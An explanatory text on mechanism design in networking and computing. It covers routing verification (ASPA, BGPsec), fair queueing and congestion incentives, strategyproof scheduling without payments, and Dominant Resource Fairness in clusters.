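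Carol's first lie would pass this check, because CD correctly names D as the destination. Networks can detect it with a newer kind of record, Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), in which each network publishes a signed list of its providers. D would list Ann and Bill, so Bill could see that D does not buy connectivity from Carol and reject her route. APNIC (2026), the Asia-Pacific registry, explains ASPA with a similar forged route.

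The number of networks publishing such lists is growing fast from a low base. *RPKI's 2025 Year in Review* (Snijders, 2026) counted 87 at the end of 2024 and 556 a year later. *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them* (Zhang, 2026) found 4,136 by 16 November 2026, or about 5% of all networks. Nine of the 15 providers that appear in the most lists had not published their own. Few networks check the lists so far. In June, *ASPA* (Bruijnzeels, 2026) named only three pieces of routing software that could check them, with Cisco's version still in testing.

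ASPA shows who D's providers are but not which routes D has offered them, so it verifies less than the theorem requires. It can also detect a network that breaks the third Gao-Rexford condition by passing a route from one provider to another, so it helps to enforce one of the theorem's assumptions. Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the draft standard, *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects*, that a provider may be able to deceive its own customers without detection. They consider this unrealistic, since the customer could sue or leave. But in the example with incoming traffic, Carol is a provider who lies to win her customer's business, and the threat of losing him deters her only if he is likely to find out.

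BGPsec, defined in Lepinski and Sriram's *BGPsec Protocol Specification* (2017), is the closest match to route verification. Every network that passes on an announcement signs it, so the recipient can check that each network on the route authorised it. BGPsec's deployment is limited, according to *ASPA* (2026), a post by FastNetMon, which sells network security software. If Bill and D both used BGPsec and Bill rejected unsigned routes, Carol could not invent a link to D, because she would have no signature from D. She could still announce the route CD and send Bill's traffic through Ann, because D would have signed CD.

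## Can routers make it worthwhile for senders to slow down?

Once networks have chosen their routes, the traffic still has to fit through the links. Computers send data in small pieces called packets. A *router*, a machine that joins several links, queues packets when they arrive faster than the outgoing link can carry them, and drops packets when the queue is full.

The usual defence against congestion is for senders to slow down voluntarily. APNIC's *Measuring Explicit Congestion Notification* (2025) notes that most Internet traffic still uses the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) or a close relative, in which the sender adjusts its rate using feedback from the receiver. The sender slows down when packets go missing or delays grow, and otherwise speeds up gradually.

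Nagle (1984), in *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks*, described how a network can suffer "congestion collapse" when senders do not adapt. As queues grow, confirmations take longer to come back than senders are prepared to wait, so the senders transmit extra copies of the same packets. The copies lengthen the queues further, until each packet crosses the network several times. The Internet suffered a series of these collapses in 1986, and Van Jacobson and Michael Karels responded with the first algorithm for slowing senders down.

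Voluntary sharing is difficult because a sender does not know how many others it is competing with. *Contracts* (2025) gives the example of one sender that imitates the combined traffic of three. A rival cannot tell whether it faces one sender or three, although its fair share is a half in the first case and a quarter in the second. Senders therefore rely on an unwritten agreement, for example that each will calculate its rate by applying the same formula to the share of its packets that are lost.

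That agreement has weakened. *On the Future of Congestion Control for the Public Internet* (Brown, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, 2020) cites measurements of BBR, an algorithm that Google uses for YouTube. A single BBR *flow*, or stream of packets between two programs, took 35–40% of a link while competing with up to 16 flows that used Cubic, the Linux default. An equal share among 17 flows would have been about 6%. BBR's designers had meant it to share fairly with older versions of TCP.

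### What a first-come-first-served queue rewards

Suppose Ann, Bill and Carol share a link that carries 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s). Ann wants to send 2, Bill 5 and Carol 20. If the router sends packets in order of arrival and drops whatever doesn't fit, about the same fraction of each sender's packets gets through, so Ann gets about 0.7 Mbit/s, Bill 1.9 and Carol 7.4.

*Max-min fairness* makes the smallest share as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on, without giving anyone more than they asked for. An equal split would give them 3.3 each, but Ann needs only 2. That leaves 8 for Bill and Carol, who get 4 each. The table shows what each rule gives Ann, Bill and Carol, in that order, when Carol changes her rate.

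| Carol sends | First come, first served | Max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8, 4.5, 3.6 | 2, 4, 4 |
| 20 | 0.7, 1.9, 7.4 | 2, 4, 4 |
| 100 | 0.2, 0.5, 9.3 | 2, 4, 4 |

With a first-come-first-served queue, Carol loses half her share by slowing from 20 to 4, and gains by speeding up to 100.

Max-min fairness removes this incentive because each sender's cap depends only on the other senders' requests. Here the cap is 3.3 for Ann and 4 for Bill and Carol. Each sender gets the smaller of their request and their cap. If each sender wants a share as close as possible to the amount they can use, asking for that amount is best whatever the others do. The rule is therefore strategyproof, and it has no dictator. As with the median, this is possible because preferences are single-peaked.

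Max-min fairness depends on how much capacity each sender can use, but not on how much the traffic is worth. If Bill's packets carry emergency calls and Carol's carry a film she will watch next week, Bill and Carol still get 4 each.

### Nagle's separate queues

Nagle (1985), in *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage*, used a thought experiment to show that more storage in the routers would not solve the problem. Packets at the time had a default lifetime of 15 seconds, and every router subtracted at least one second. In an overloaded router with unlimited storage, the queue grows until packets wait for almost their whole lifetime. The packets it does send have one second left, so the next router discards them and nothing reaches its destination.

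Nagle compared the network to a common pasture, where each user gains by taking more but everyone ends up worse off. He considered three remedies. Voluntary agreement tends to break down as the number of users grows. Orders from an authority work only where good behaviour is easy to define and monitor. Brazil, for example, had banned devices that automatically redialled failed telephone calls. The third remedy was to change the rules of the game and "make it pay to be well-behaved".

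He proposed giving each source its own queue in the router and sending one packet from each non-empty queue in turn. If Carol sends a thousand packets at once, she only lengthens her own queue. Her best strategy is to keep exactly one packet waiting, because she then never misses a turn and her packets wait as little as possible.

### How fair queueing chooses which packet to send

Nagle's rule favours senders with long packets, because it counts packets and ignores their length. Demers, Keshav and Shenker (1989), in *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm*, corrected this by imitating a router that sends a single bit from each non-empty queue in turn. No real router could work that way, but it can calculate when each packet would have finished:

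1. The router counts the rounds that the imaginary bit-by-bit router would have completed. The more queues there are with packets in them, the longer each round takes.
2. When a packet arrives, it gets a starting number. This is the current round or the finishing number of the same sender's previous packet, whichever is larger.
3. The packet's finishing number is its starting number plus its length in bits.
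4. Whenever the link is free, the router sends the waiting packet with the smallest finishing number.

Suppose Ann's packets are 500 bits long and Carol's are 1,200, and both have many packets waiting from round 0. Ann's finishing numbers are 500, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 and 2,500, and Carol's first two are 1,200 and 2,400. The router therefore sends two of Ann's packets, one of Carol's, two more of Ann's and another of Carol's. By then Ann has sent 2,000 bits and Carol 2,400, and Ann's next packet brings her to 2,500. Under Nagle's rule, Carol would send 2.4 times as much as Ann.

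If Carol adds ten more packets, the new packets get the numbers 3,600, 4,800 and so on, and none of them overtakes a packet that Ann already has waiting. A sender also cannot save up turns by staying idle, since a packet that arrives at an empty queue never starts earlier than the current round. At any moment, the number of bits each sender has sent differs from the bit-by-bit ideal by at most the length of the longest packet.

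Fair queueing rewards light users with shorter delays. Demers and colleagues considered an interactive user who sends an occasional packet through a router where three senders of large files together always have 15 packets waiting. The packet's average wait is the time it takes to send 14.5 packets under first-come-first-served and 1.5 under fair queueing. A variant that slightly backdates packets from senders who have been idle reduces the wait to 0.5.

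### How the router chooses which packet to drop

If a packet arrives when the storage is full, the router drops the last packet of whichever sender is using the most space, but doesn't change that sender's finishing numbers. If it drops Carol's packet with the number 3,600, her next packet still starts at 3,600, so she has used up part of her turn on a packet that never went out.

Under fair queueing, a sender who ignores lost packets gets less than the fair share. Demers and colleagues simulated a sender that transmitted at twice the link's speed and never slowed down, alongside one sender of large files and one interactive user. With a first-come-first-served queue, the aggressive sender shut out the other two almost completely. With fair queueing, the other two got their fair shares and the aggressive sender got much less than its own.

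Another of their simulations tested more directly whether senders benefit from slowing down. Two senders used Jacobson and Karels's method, and two used an older one that did not adjust to congestion. The older method got more data through when the queue was first-come-first-served, and the newer one got more through under fair queueing. An operator would therefore have a selfish reason to install software that slows down only if the routers used fair queueing.

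Fair queueing still needs senders to behave sensibly. In a simulation of an overloaded network with fair queueing, where all the senders used the older method, repeated packets and long waits before resending left useful traffic 12% below the optimum. Demers and colleagues considered their simulations too limited to be conclusive.

### When every user is greedy

Demers and colleagues took existing sending methods as given. In *Making Greed Work in Networks*, Shenker examined the Nash equilibria that result when each user picks the sending rate that suits them best. Each user in the model likes a higher rate and dislikes having many packets waiting, but users may weigh the two differently.

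Suppose Ann sends at 10% of the link's capacity, Bill at 20% and Carol at 50%. Shenker's formulas give the average number of packets each sender has at the router, and the table shows how these averages change if Carol raises her rate to 60%.

| Rule | Carol's rate | Ann's packets | Bill's packets | Carol's packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| First come, first served | 60% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
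| Fair Share | 50% | 0.14 | 0.43 | 3.43 |
| Fair Share | 60% | 0.14 | 0.43 | 8.43 |

Fair Share, a relative of fair queueing, sorts traffic into priority classes. Everyone's first 10% goes into the top class, the next 10% from Bill and Carol goes into the second, and the rest of Carol's traffic goes last. Carol therefore bears all the delay that her extra packets cause. In a first-come-first-served queue, she doubles the number of packets that Ann and Bill have waiting.

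Shenker proved that Fair Share guarantees a single, fair equilibrium that users can reach quickly by trial and error, while a first-come-first-served queue guarantees none of this. But no rule of this kind can guarantee an efficient equilibrium, one where nobody could gain without someone else losing. Under Fair Share, the inefficiency comes from the smaller senders. If Ann raises her rate from 10% to 15% while Carol sends at 50%, Ann's own queue grows by 0.13 packets and Carol's by 1.5, but Ann has no reason to care about Carol's.

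Cooperative senders could reach an efficient outcome, so Shenker had to argue that selfishness was the better assumption. Cooperation requires a single sending algorithm that everybody accepts, and fails as soon as some people cheat. It also requires users to state their preferences in advance. Selfish users can adjust their sending rate until they like the result, as people adjust the contrast on a television.

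### Full links and honest senders

Godfrey, Schapira and colleagues (2010) found in *Incentive compatibility and dynamics of congestion control* that efficiency and incentive compatibility are possible together under a weaker notion of efficiency, which requires only that no capacity is wasted. The routers must use either strict priority or weighted fair queueing, and the senders must use one of a family of protocols called Probing Increase Educated Decrease. These protocols raise the sending rate to probe for spare capacity and lower it in response to what they find.

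Strict priority applies the priority order from the division of machines to packets. If Ann comes first, Bill second and Carol third, they get 2, 5 and 3 Mbit/s, and if Carol comes first, she gets all 10. In either order, a sender's rate doesn't affect how much those ahead of them get. Weighted fair queueing is fair queueing in which some senders get more bits per round than others. With equal weights, Carol would find by probing that 4 Mbit/s gets through and anything more is lost, so she gives up nothing by following the protocol.

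Repeatedly choosing the best response to what others are doing is not always wise, because a player may gain by acting against its immediate interest to change what the others do. *Best-Response Mechanisms* identifies a class of games where a player cannot gain this way as long as the others keep choosing their best responses. The class includes models of both TCP and BGP.

Strict priority and weighted fair queueing both require the router to treat packets differently depending on who sent them. Godfrey and colleagues asked whether a simpler router could do as well. Their answer was partly negative, because no policy that satisfies a condition they call "locality" can guarantee both efficiency and incentive compatibility.

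A router that delivers the same fraction of everyone's packets cannot both keep a link full and deter senders from raising their rates. Suppose ten senders with equal rates exactly fill a link, and one of them raises its rate by 10%. Total traffic rises by only 1%, so the router has to drop about 1% of all packets, and the faster sender still gets almost 9% more packets through. To remove that gain, the router would have to drop about 9% of everyone's packets, leaving about 8% of the link unused.

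In a network with several routers, dropping packets at one router changes the load on the next. Godfrey and colleagues found that this feedback can make the flows' shares change in complex ways even if every sender transmits at a fixed rate.

### Who counts as one sender?

Equal shares do little good unless the router can tell senders apart. Nagle pointed out that a malicious sender could put many different source addresses on its packets and collect a share for each. An auction bidder can similarly exploit VCG by using false names. In both cases, the remedy would be to require something for each extra identity, such as money or computation.

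Demers and colleagues compared four definitions of a user and found a problem with each:

- If each source gets one share, a busy file server gets no more than a single reader.
- If each destination gets one share, an attacker can use up a victim's share by sending it junk.
- If each program gets one share, people will run several at once.
- If each pair of source and destination gets one share, an attacker can send packets to many destinations.

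They chose pairs as the best compromise. Their rule can also give some pairs more bits per round than others, but they called the politics of assigning these weights "truly vexing".

In 2020, Brown and colleagues proposed that a customer's contract with an access provider should also fix the customer's share when a link is congested. They cite Bob Briscoe's objection that flows are not the Internet's economic actors, so equal shares per flow have no justification. The next network would treat the customer's traffic as part of the provider's traffic, under the provider's own contract. Senders could then use any algorithm they liked. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that if two customers of one provider meet congestion in the next network, that network cannot tell which of them paid for the larger share.

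### How much do flows compete today?

Three years later, a partly overlapping group argued that competition between sending algorithms might rarely matter any more. Brown, Kothari and colleagues (2023), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention*, point out that two flows compete only if they share part of a path, that part is the bottleneck, and they wait in the same queue there. They give several reasons why this should be uncommon:

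- Many providers expand the links between networks before they are more than 60–70% full.
- Providers limit each customer to the speed they paid for, and usually separate customers from each other.
- Most flows end before the sending algorithm has any effect.
- Most data is video, which has a maximum useful rate. Even streamed video games need only 20–30 Mbit/s.

Brown and colleagues tested this on speed tests that users ran in June 2023. Of the 4,133 tests with enough data, the application or the receiver limited 4,008 at some point, and another 90 appeared to use mobile networks, which already separate users. That left 35 tests, fewer than 1%, in which competition could plausibly have set the speed. But the filter removed a test even if the application or receiver had limited it only briefly, so it may have removed some tests that also faced competition. Brown and colleagues call their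 claim a hypothesis and say that such data cannot settle it, because the data do not show what a more aggressive sender would have got.

If providers separate customers but not flows, flows within the same home still compete. This is harmless if one person runs the competing programs and can pause one. It matters more if the flows come from rival companies, since each company chooses its own algorithm and gains if its video loads faster than the other's.

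Recent measurements suggest that this gap still exists. *Characterizing the Configuration of Starlink Queuing* (2026) describes an experiment on the satellite network Starlink in which researchers started ten Cubic flows and added ten BBR flows 30 seconds later. The resulting speeds were not compatible with max-min fairness, so the researchers concluded that Starlink does not give each flow its own fair queue. Starlink could still separate one customer's traffic from another's.

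The American provider Comcast has deployed a design with two queues, one of them for traffic that needs low delay. Ledesma and Livingood (2025) reported in *Dual Queue & AQM Interplay Between CCAs and Speed Tests* that it had reached more than 7.5 million homes by July 2025, and *ISP Dual Queue Networking Deployment* (2026) gives a figure of over ten million for January 2026. The design can shorten delays for video calls, but it cannot protect a flow from a more aggressive one in the same queue.

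Routers have a limited number of queues, which is one obstacle to full fair queueing. *Managing Congestion Control Heterogeneity on the Internet with Approximate Performance Isolation*, a presentation to Internet engineers, calls fair queueing the ideal solution but says that the Internet has "too many flows and too few queues". It proposes using a handful of queues and grouping flows that need a similar balance of speed and delay. Flows in a group would still compete, but mostly with others that behave similarly.

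Where routers use fair queueing, a sender who knows that their share is protected doesn't have to fill the queue to defend it, and can slow down until the delay suits them. Bachl (2022), in *Fair Queuing Aware Congestion Control*, built an algorithm that detects fair queueing on a path with more than 95% accuracy.

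## Can a scheduler get honest reports without paying for them?

A *scheduler*, the program that decides which job runs on which machine and when, has to plan before the work is done, whereas a router can count the packets that reach it. The scheduler may need to know how long a job will run, how fast a machine is or how much memory a program uses, and it often has to ask someone with a stake in the answer.

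### Job lengths

Suppose three jobs must run on two identical machines. Ann's takes 2 hours, and Bill's and Carol's take 1 hour each. Each owner wants their job finished as early as possible, while the operator wants a short *makespan*, the time when the last job finishes.

Under a longest-first rule, a machine that becomes free starts the longest job still waiting. Suppose the rule breaks ties in Bill's favour. Ann's and Bill's jobs start immediately, Carol's starts after 1 hour, and all three are done after 2 hours, the shortest time possible. But if Carol claims that her job takes 1.1 hours, it starts before Bill's, and she gets her result after 1 hour instead of 2.

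Under shortest-first, overstating a job's length can only delay its start. Understating it doesn't help either if the scheduler stops each job when its claimed time runs out. Shortest-first with this cutoff is therefore strategyproof, but Bill's and Carol's jobs now run before Ann's, which finishes after 3 hours.

Angel, Bampis and Pascual (2006), in *Truthful algorithms for scheduling selfish tasks on parallel machines*, give approximation ratios on m identical machines of 4/3 − 1/(3m) for longest-first and 2 − 1/m for shortest-first. On two machines, these are 7/6 and 3/2. The three jobs above are a worst case for shortest-first. A worst case for longest-first is five jobs of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 hours, which it finishes in 7 hours, although 6 would be enough.

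No deterministic honest rule has a better ratio than shortest-first. Suppose three owners each have a one-hour job and there are two machines. At least one owner, say Carol, waits 2 hours or more for her result. If she claims that her job takes 2 hours, the best possible makespan is still 2, since the other two jobs fit on one machine. A rule with a ratio below 3/2 must then schedule every job to finish before hour 3, so Carol's job must start before hour 1. The job really takes only an hour, so she gets her result before hour 2, sooner than if she had told the truth. With m machines and more one-hour jobs, the same argument gives a lower bound of 2 − 1/m on the ratio.

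### Mixing an honest rule with a good one

Angel and colleagues improve on this by having the scheduler choose at random between two rules. It uses a delayed version of shortest-first with probability m/(m + 1), and longest-first with probability 1/(m + 1). In the delayed version, the machines take turns and each job starts when 1/m of the previous job has run. With the original three jobs, Carol's starts at 0, Bill's at half an hour and Ann's at 1 hour. The makespan is again 3 hours, and the delays do not worsen the ratio of 2 − 1/m.

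With two machines, longest-first therefore applies with probability 1/3. If Carol claims 1.1 hours, she moves behind Bill under the delayed rule and ahead of him under longest-first. She then loses half an hour with probability 2/3 and gains an hour with probability 1/3, so on average she gains nothing.

The same balance holds in general. If a lie moves Carol's job past other jobs with a total length of L, longest-first starts it at most L earlier, and the delayed rule starts it L/m later. The probabilities make these effects cancel on average. As with the random rules for placing a server, this removes the incentive to lie only before the draw. If Carol knew that longest-first would apply, she would pad her job.

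An argument like the one with three jobs also limits honest random rules. Suppose two machines share a thousand tiny jobs that add up to 1 hour of work. The machines need at least half an hour, so the average wait before a job starts is at least about a quarter of an hour, and some owner must expect to wait that long. Under an honest rule, that owner must still expect to wait at least as long after claiming to need a full hour. If the claim is true, the expected makespan is at least about 1.25 hours, although 1 hour would be enough. On m machines, no honest random rule can guarantee an expected makespan below 3/2 − 1/(2m) times the shortest possible.

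| Machines | Longest-first (not honest) | Shortest-first | Random mixture | Limit for honest random rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.50 | 1.39 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 1.85 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 1.33 | 1.99 | 1.98 | 1.50 |

The mixture helps noticeably on two machines but hardly at all on a hundred, because with a hundred machines the scheduler uses longest-first only about 1% of the time. *Randomized truthful algorithms for scheduling selfish tasks on parallel machines* shows that some other random rules also get honest reports if the scheduler may take more than polynomial time to compute the schedule.

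These results assume that Carol gets her result as soon as her job finishes. If the scheduler instead holds the result until her claimed time has passed, a large exaggeration delays it. In the argument with three one-hour jobs, claiming 2 hours would then no longer help her, although claiming 1.1 hours under longest-first still would.

Angel and colleagues studied this version on two machines, with each owner choosing a machine for their job. One machine always runs its shortest job first. The other does so with probability 2/3 and otherwise runs its longest job first. The ratio is 13/9, or about 1.44, but the rule ensures honest reports only if job lengths come from a coarse list, such as the powers of 1.5. Owners then cannot exaggerate slightly, and exaggerating a lot leaves them worse off.

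An operator may care more about how long important jobs take than about when the last job finishes. Angel, Bampis and colleagues study this case in *Truthfulness for the sum of weighted completion times*, where the goal is to minimise the sum of all finishing times, each weighted by the job's importance. Without payments, no deterministic honest rule has a ratio below 2 for this goal, and no random one has a ratio below 3/2.

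### Machines that must run as slowly as they claimed

Sometimes the machines belong to agents too. Suppose several university departments lend computers to a shared pool, and each wants the others to do the work. The scheduler has one task and wants to give it to the machine that would finish it soonest. If claims have no consequences, every department will say its machine is very slow.

Koutsoupias's *Scheduling without payments* showed that a scheduler can get honest reports and still guarantee a ratio if each machine stays occupied for at least as long as its owner claimed. If a department says that a task will take 5 hours when it really takes 2, and gets the task, its machine is occupied for 5 hours. If it says 1, the task still takes 2. Koutsoupias justifies this assumption on the grounds that others may be able to watch the machine while it works, and its owner cannot risk being caught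 lying.

Under this assumption, owners have no reason to lie exactly when the rule meets two conditions. A machine's chance of getting the task must not rise with its claimed time, or its owner could reduce their expected work by claiming to be faster. The chance multiplied by the claimed time must not fall as the claim rises, or the owner could reduce their expected work by claiming to be slower.

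Suppose Ann's machine needs 1 hour for a task and Bill's needs 20. A simple rule gets honest reports by assigning the task to each machine with probability inversely proportional to its claimed time. Ann's machine gets the task with probability 20/21 and Bill's with probability 1/21. On average, each machine works for 20/21 of an hour, and the task takes about 1.9 hours. With n machines, this rule's approximation ratio is n.

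Koutsoupias's better rule for two machines gives the task to the slower one with probability

(faster time) / (2 × slower time),

which is 1/40 here. The expected time is 0.975 + 0.5 = 1.475 hours. If Bill claims 40 hours, he halves his chance of getting the task but doubles the time it would take him, so he gains nothing. If Ann claims 2 hours, her expected work rises from 0.975 hours to 1.9.

The ratio of this rule is 3/2, and no honest rule without payments can do better. Suppose both machines need 1 hour and each gets the task with probability 1/2. (If a rule favours one of them, the operator can first swap the names at random, which does not worsen the ratio.) Now let Bill's machine need M hours. His expected work must be at least half an hour, because otherwise he would have claimed M when his machine needed only 1. When M is very large, his chance of getting the task is tiny, so Ann's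 machine almost always gets it and works for nearly an hour on average. Together they work for nearly 1.5 hours on average, while the best possible total is 1 hour.

With one fast machine and n − 1 very slow ones, the same reasoning applies to each slow machine. Each adds about half an hour, so the ratio is at least 1 + (n − 1)/2 = (n + 1)/2. Koutsoupias gives a rule that gets honest reports and achieves this ratio, which is 5.5 for ten machines.

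An operator with many tasks can run the rule separately for each one. The total working time then stays within a factor of (n + 1)/2 of the best possible, but the makespan may be further from optimal because several tasks can be assigned to the same machine. Koutsoupias's guarantee for the makespan is a factor of n(n + 1)/2, or 55 for ten machines.

Giannakopoulos, Koutsoupias and Kyropoulou (2018), in *The Anarchy of Scheduling Without Money*, reduced this to n. They first found an honest rule that achieves the shortest possible makespan when the scheduler can split each task among machines. With a single task, the machines finish together if each does a share inversely proportional to its time, as in the simple rule above. When the scheduler cannot split tasks, it assigns each task at random, using the shares as probabilities, and the makespan grows by a factor of at most n.

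### Better results from rules that are not honest

If it is enough that the machines reach a Nash equilibrium, a different rule does almost perfectly for one task. One version of the rule that Giannakopoulos and colleagues designed for two machines works as follows:

- If the two claims are equal, it tosses a coin.
- If they differ by less than 10%, the machine with the lower claim gets the task with probability 1/10, and the other gets it with probability 9/10.
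- If they differ by more, the machine with the higher claim gets the task with a probability of one tenth of the lower claim divided by the higher one. Otherwise the other machine gets it.

If Ann's machine needs 1 hour and Bill's needs 20, honest claims are an equilibrium. Bill gets the task with probability 1/200, so the expected time is 0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 20 = 1.095 hours, compared with 1.475 hours under the best honest rule.

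Honesty fails when the machines are alike. If both need 1 hour and say so, each has a one-half chance of getting the task, but Ann can cut hers to one tenth by claiming 0.95 hours. One stable outcome is that Ann claims 1 hour and Bill claims 11. Bill then has a 1/110 chance of working for 11 hours, which is a tenth of an hour on average, and no other claim would reduce that. The task takes 1.09 hours on average, so the operator loses little by believing him. Even in the worst equilibrium, this rule takes at most 10% longer than the best possible time, and a more extreme version of the rule makes this loss as small as the operator likes.

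According to the revelation principle, a rule based on truthful reports should be able to do equally well. The principle fails here because a machine is bound by its claim. If Bill falsely claims 11 hours and gets the task, he must work for 11 hours. If he instead reported the truth and the rule treated it as a claim of 11, he would work for only 1 hour, so his incentives would be different.

The design of the rule matters. If the scheduler gives the task to the machine with the lowest claim, there is an equilibrium in which the slower machine always does the work, no matter how much slower it is. The advantage over honest rules also disappears with many tasks. Running the almost perfect rule separately for each task gives a price of anarchy close to n for the makespan, about the same as the best honest rule.

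### Average machines

The ratio of (n + 1)/2 comes from a case with one fast machine and many extremely slow ones. *Average-case Approximation Ratio of Scheduling without Payments* (Zhang, 2017) shows that when the machines' times are independent draws from the same distribution, the average ratio of Koutsoupias's rule for one task stays below a constant, however many machines there are.

*On Scheduling Mechanisms Beyond the Worst Case* (Gao and Zhang, 2022) derives the constant that the ratio approaches as the number of machines grows, and extends the result to many tasks. For one task, the constant is 1 divided by the average of t₀/t, where t is a machine's time and t₀ is the shortest possible time. If times are equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 2 hours, the constant is about 1.44, while the worst-case ratio for 100 machines is 50.5. If they lie between 1 and 10 hours, it is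 about 3.9, so the mechanism still wastes a lot of time when the machines are very unequal.

Gao and Zhang also proved that Koutsoupias's rule never takes longer on average than the simple inversely proportional rule, whatever the machines' times. But with many similar machines, the two rules approach the same ratio, so an operator could reasonably choose the simple one.

### How users cheat in real clusters

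Cluster schedulers often have to share out several resources at once. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, describes two cases of users gaming such systems. In one, a search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy enough, for example 80% of the time. Some users reached the target with busy loops, which occupy a processor without doing useful work.

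A cloud provider ran programs in two steps, each with its own quota. The "map" step processed pieces of data separately, and the "reduce" step combined the results. Some users discovered that the map quota was low, so they ran map work in the places meant for reduce work.

These are anecdotes about unnamed companies, with no count of how often lying occurred. However, Wang, Li and Liang say in *Dominant Resource Fairness in Cloud Computing Systems with Heterogeneous Servers* that lying about resource needs is common in real systems.

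Schedulers of the time made this worse by dividing each machine into a fixed number of *slots*, each with set amounts of processor time and memory, and running at most one task in each, whatever the task needed. A task that needed a lot of memory and little processor time wasted part of its slot. Too few slots left machines partly idle, and too many let tasks overload them.

### Dominant Resource Fairness

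Ghodsi and colleagues proposed a rule for users whose tasks need several resources in fixed proportions. In their example, two users share 9 processors (CPUs) and 18 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Each of Ann's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, and each of Bill's needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB. Each of Ann's tasks takes 1/9 of the CPUs and 2/9 of the memory, so memory is her *dominant resource*, the one she needs the largest fraction of. Bill's dominant resource is CPUs, since each of his tasks takes 1/3 of them and 1/18 of the memory.

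*Dominant Resource Fairness*, or DRF, applies max-min fairness to dominant resources, giving every user the same fraction of their dominant resource and making that fraction as large as possible. If Ann runs y tasks and Bill runs z, their fractions are 2y/9 and z/3, so z must be 2y/3. Together they use y + 3z = 3y processors, so y can be at most 3. Ann runs three tasks, Bill runs two, and each has two thirds of their dominant resource.

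A scheduler can reach this allocation without solving equations by always starting the next task of the user with the smallest dominant fraction. If it starts with Ann, it runs tasks for Ann, Bill, Ann, Bill and Ann, in that order, and then all the processors are in use.

Both users do better than they would with half the cluster each. With 4.5 CPUs and 9 GB, Ann could run 2.25 tasks and Bill 1.5, assuming for now that part of a task is worth something. Ghodsi and colleagues call this property the share guarantee, and they show that a plausible alternative, equalising the sum of each user's fractions of the two resources, lacks it. On a cluster with 70 CPUs and 70 GB, suppose each of Ann's tasks needs 2 CPUs and 2 GB, while each of Bill's needs 1 CPU and 2 GB. The alternative gives Ann 30 CPUs and 30 GB, which is less than half of either resource.

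### Why lying does not help

Ann could exaggerate or understate what her tasks need. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2012), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, give a short proof that neither helps her. Let x be the dominant fraction everyone gets when Ann is honest (2/3 in the example), and x′ the fraction they get when she lies.

If x′ is no larger than x, Ann gets at most a fraction x′ of any resource, including the one her real tasks need most, so she cannot run more of them. For example, if she claims each task needs 2 CPUs and 4 GB, x′ is one half. She gets 4.5 CPUs and 9 GB, enough for only 2.25 tasks.

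If x′ is larger than x, the other users get more of everything they need. They take more of any resource that was used up when Ann was honest, such as the processors here, which leaves less for her tasks, and her tasks need it. If she claims to need only half a CPU per task, x′ rises to 0.8. She gets 14.4 GB of memory, but Bill gets 7.2 CPUs and leaves her 1.8, which is enough for only 1.8 tasks.

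The proof assumes that each user's tasks need resources in fixed proportions, so that extra memory is useless without extra processors. This excludes programs that can make up for missing memory by computing for longer. The proof also assumes that every user needs some of every resource. Otherwise, the resource that ran out might be one that Ann doesn't use, and having less of it would not hurt her.

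Parkes and colleagues remove the second assumption by running DRF in rounds. When a resource runs out, the users who need it stop receiving more, and the others keep sharing what is left. They prove that the rule remains strategyproof and that no group of users can all gain by lying together. But one member of a group can sometimes help another, without losing anything itself, by lying so that a third user drops out early.

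A scheduler can also measure what a user's tasks consume instead of asking. A user who wants to exaggerate then has to actually waste resources, as the users with busy loops did. The proof still applies, so this would gain them nothing under DRF, but exaggerating does help under some other schedulers. Ghodsi and colleagues consider two users, Ann and Bill, whose tasks each need 1 CPU and 2 GB, on a cluster with 100 CPUs and 100 GB. The scheduler is designed to keep as much of the hardware busy as possible. If Ann claims to need 2 CPUs per task, it gives her tasks priority over Bill's because they appear to fill the cluster better.

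### Whole tasks and unequal servers

In practice, a program that needs 2 CPUs usually can't do half its work with 1. Parkes and colleagues show that no strategyproof rule can then guarantee everyone their share and also be efficient, meaning that it leaves nothing useful idle. Suppose a server has 10 GB of memory, and Ann and Bill each have tasks that need 6 GB. Only one task fits, and suppose the rule runs Ann's. Bill can now claim that his tasks need 5 GB. The share guarantee entitles him to one such task, which leaves too little room for Ann's, so an efficient rule has to give him the other 5 GB for a second task. Bill then has all 10 GB and can run his real task.

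DRF does not guarantee efficiency. If Ann's tasks need 1 GB and Bill's need 4, it reserves 5 GB for each, and Bill's last gigabyte stays idle although Ann could use it. Parkes and colleagues designed a rule that is efficient, keeps the share guarantee, and ensures that nobody would prefer another user's resources after one task's worth is removed from them, but it is not strategyproof. The loss from DRF is small if servers are large compared with tasks, so the conflict matters most for jobs that take up a big part of a machine.

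Clusters also contain different kinds of servers. Wang and colleagues consider one server with 2 CPUs and 12 GB, and another with 12 CPUs and 2 GB. Each of Ann's tasks needs 0.2 CPUs and 1 GB, and each of Bill's needs 1 CPU and 0.2 GB. If the operator runs DRF separately on each server, each user can run only 6 tasks. If Ann gets the first server and Bill the second, each can run 10. Their rule finds this division by equalising each user's fraction of the whole cluster's resources, and they prove that it remains strategyproof as long as tasks are divisible.

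In simulations with records from a Google cluster, a practical version of this rule used the hardware much better than slot-based scheduling and finished jobs sooner. Another variant remains strategyproof when some jobs can run only on certain machines.

### What an honest division costs

DRF is designed to equalize shares, so the total value it produces can fall well short of the maximum. Parkes and colleagues measure a user's value by the fraction of their dominant resource that they can use. Suppose Ann needs only processors, Bill needs only memory, and 98 other users need both equally. Giving Ann all the processors and Bill all the memory produces the largest possible total, 2. DRF gives all 100 users 1/99 of their dominant resource, for a total of about 1.01. With m resources and enough users, the loss approaches a factor of m.

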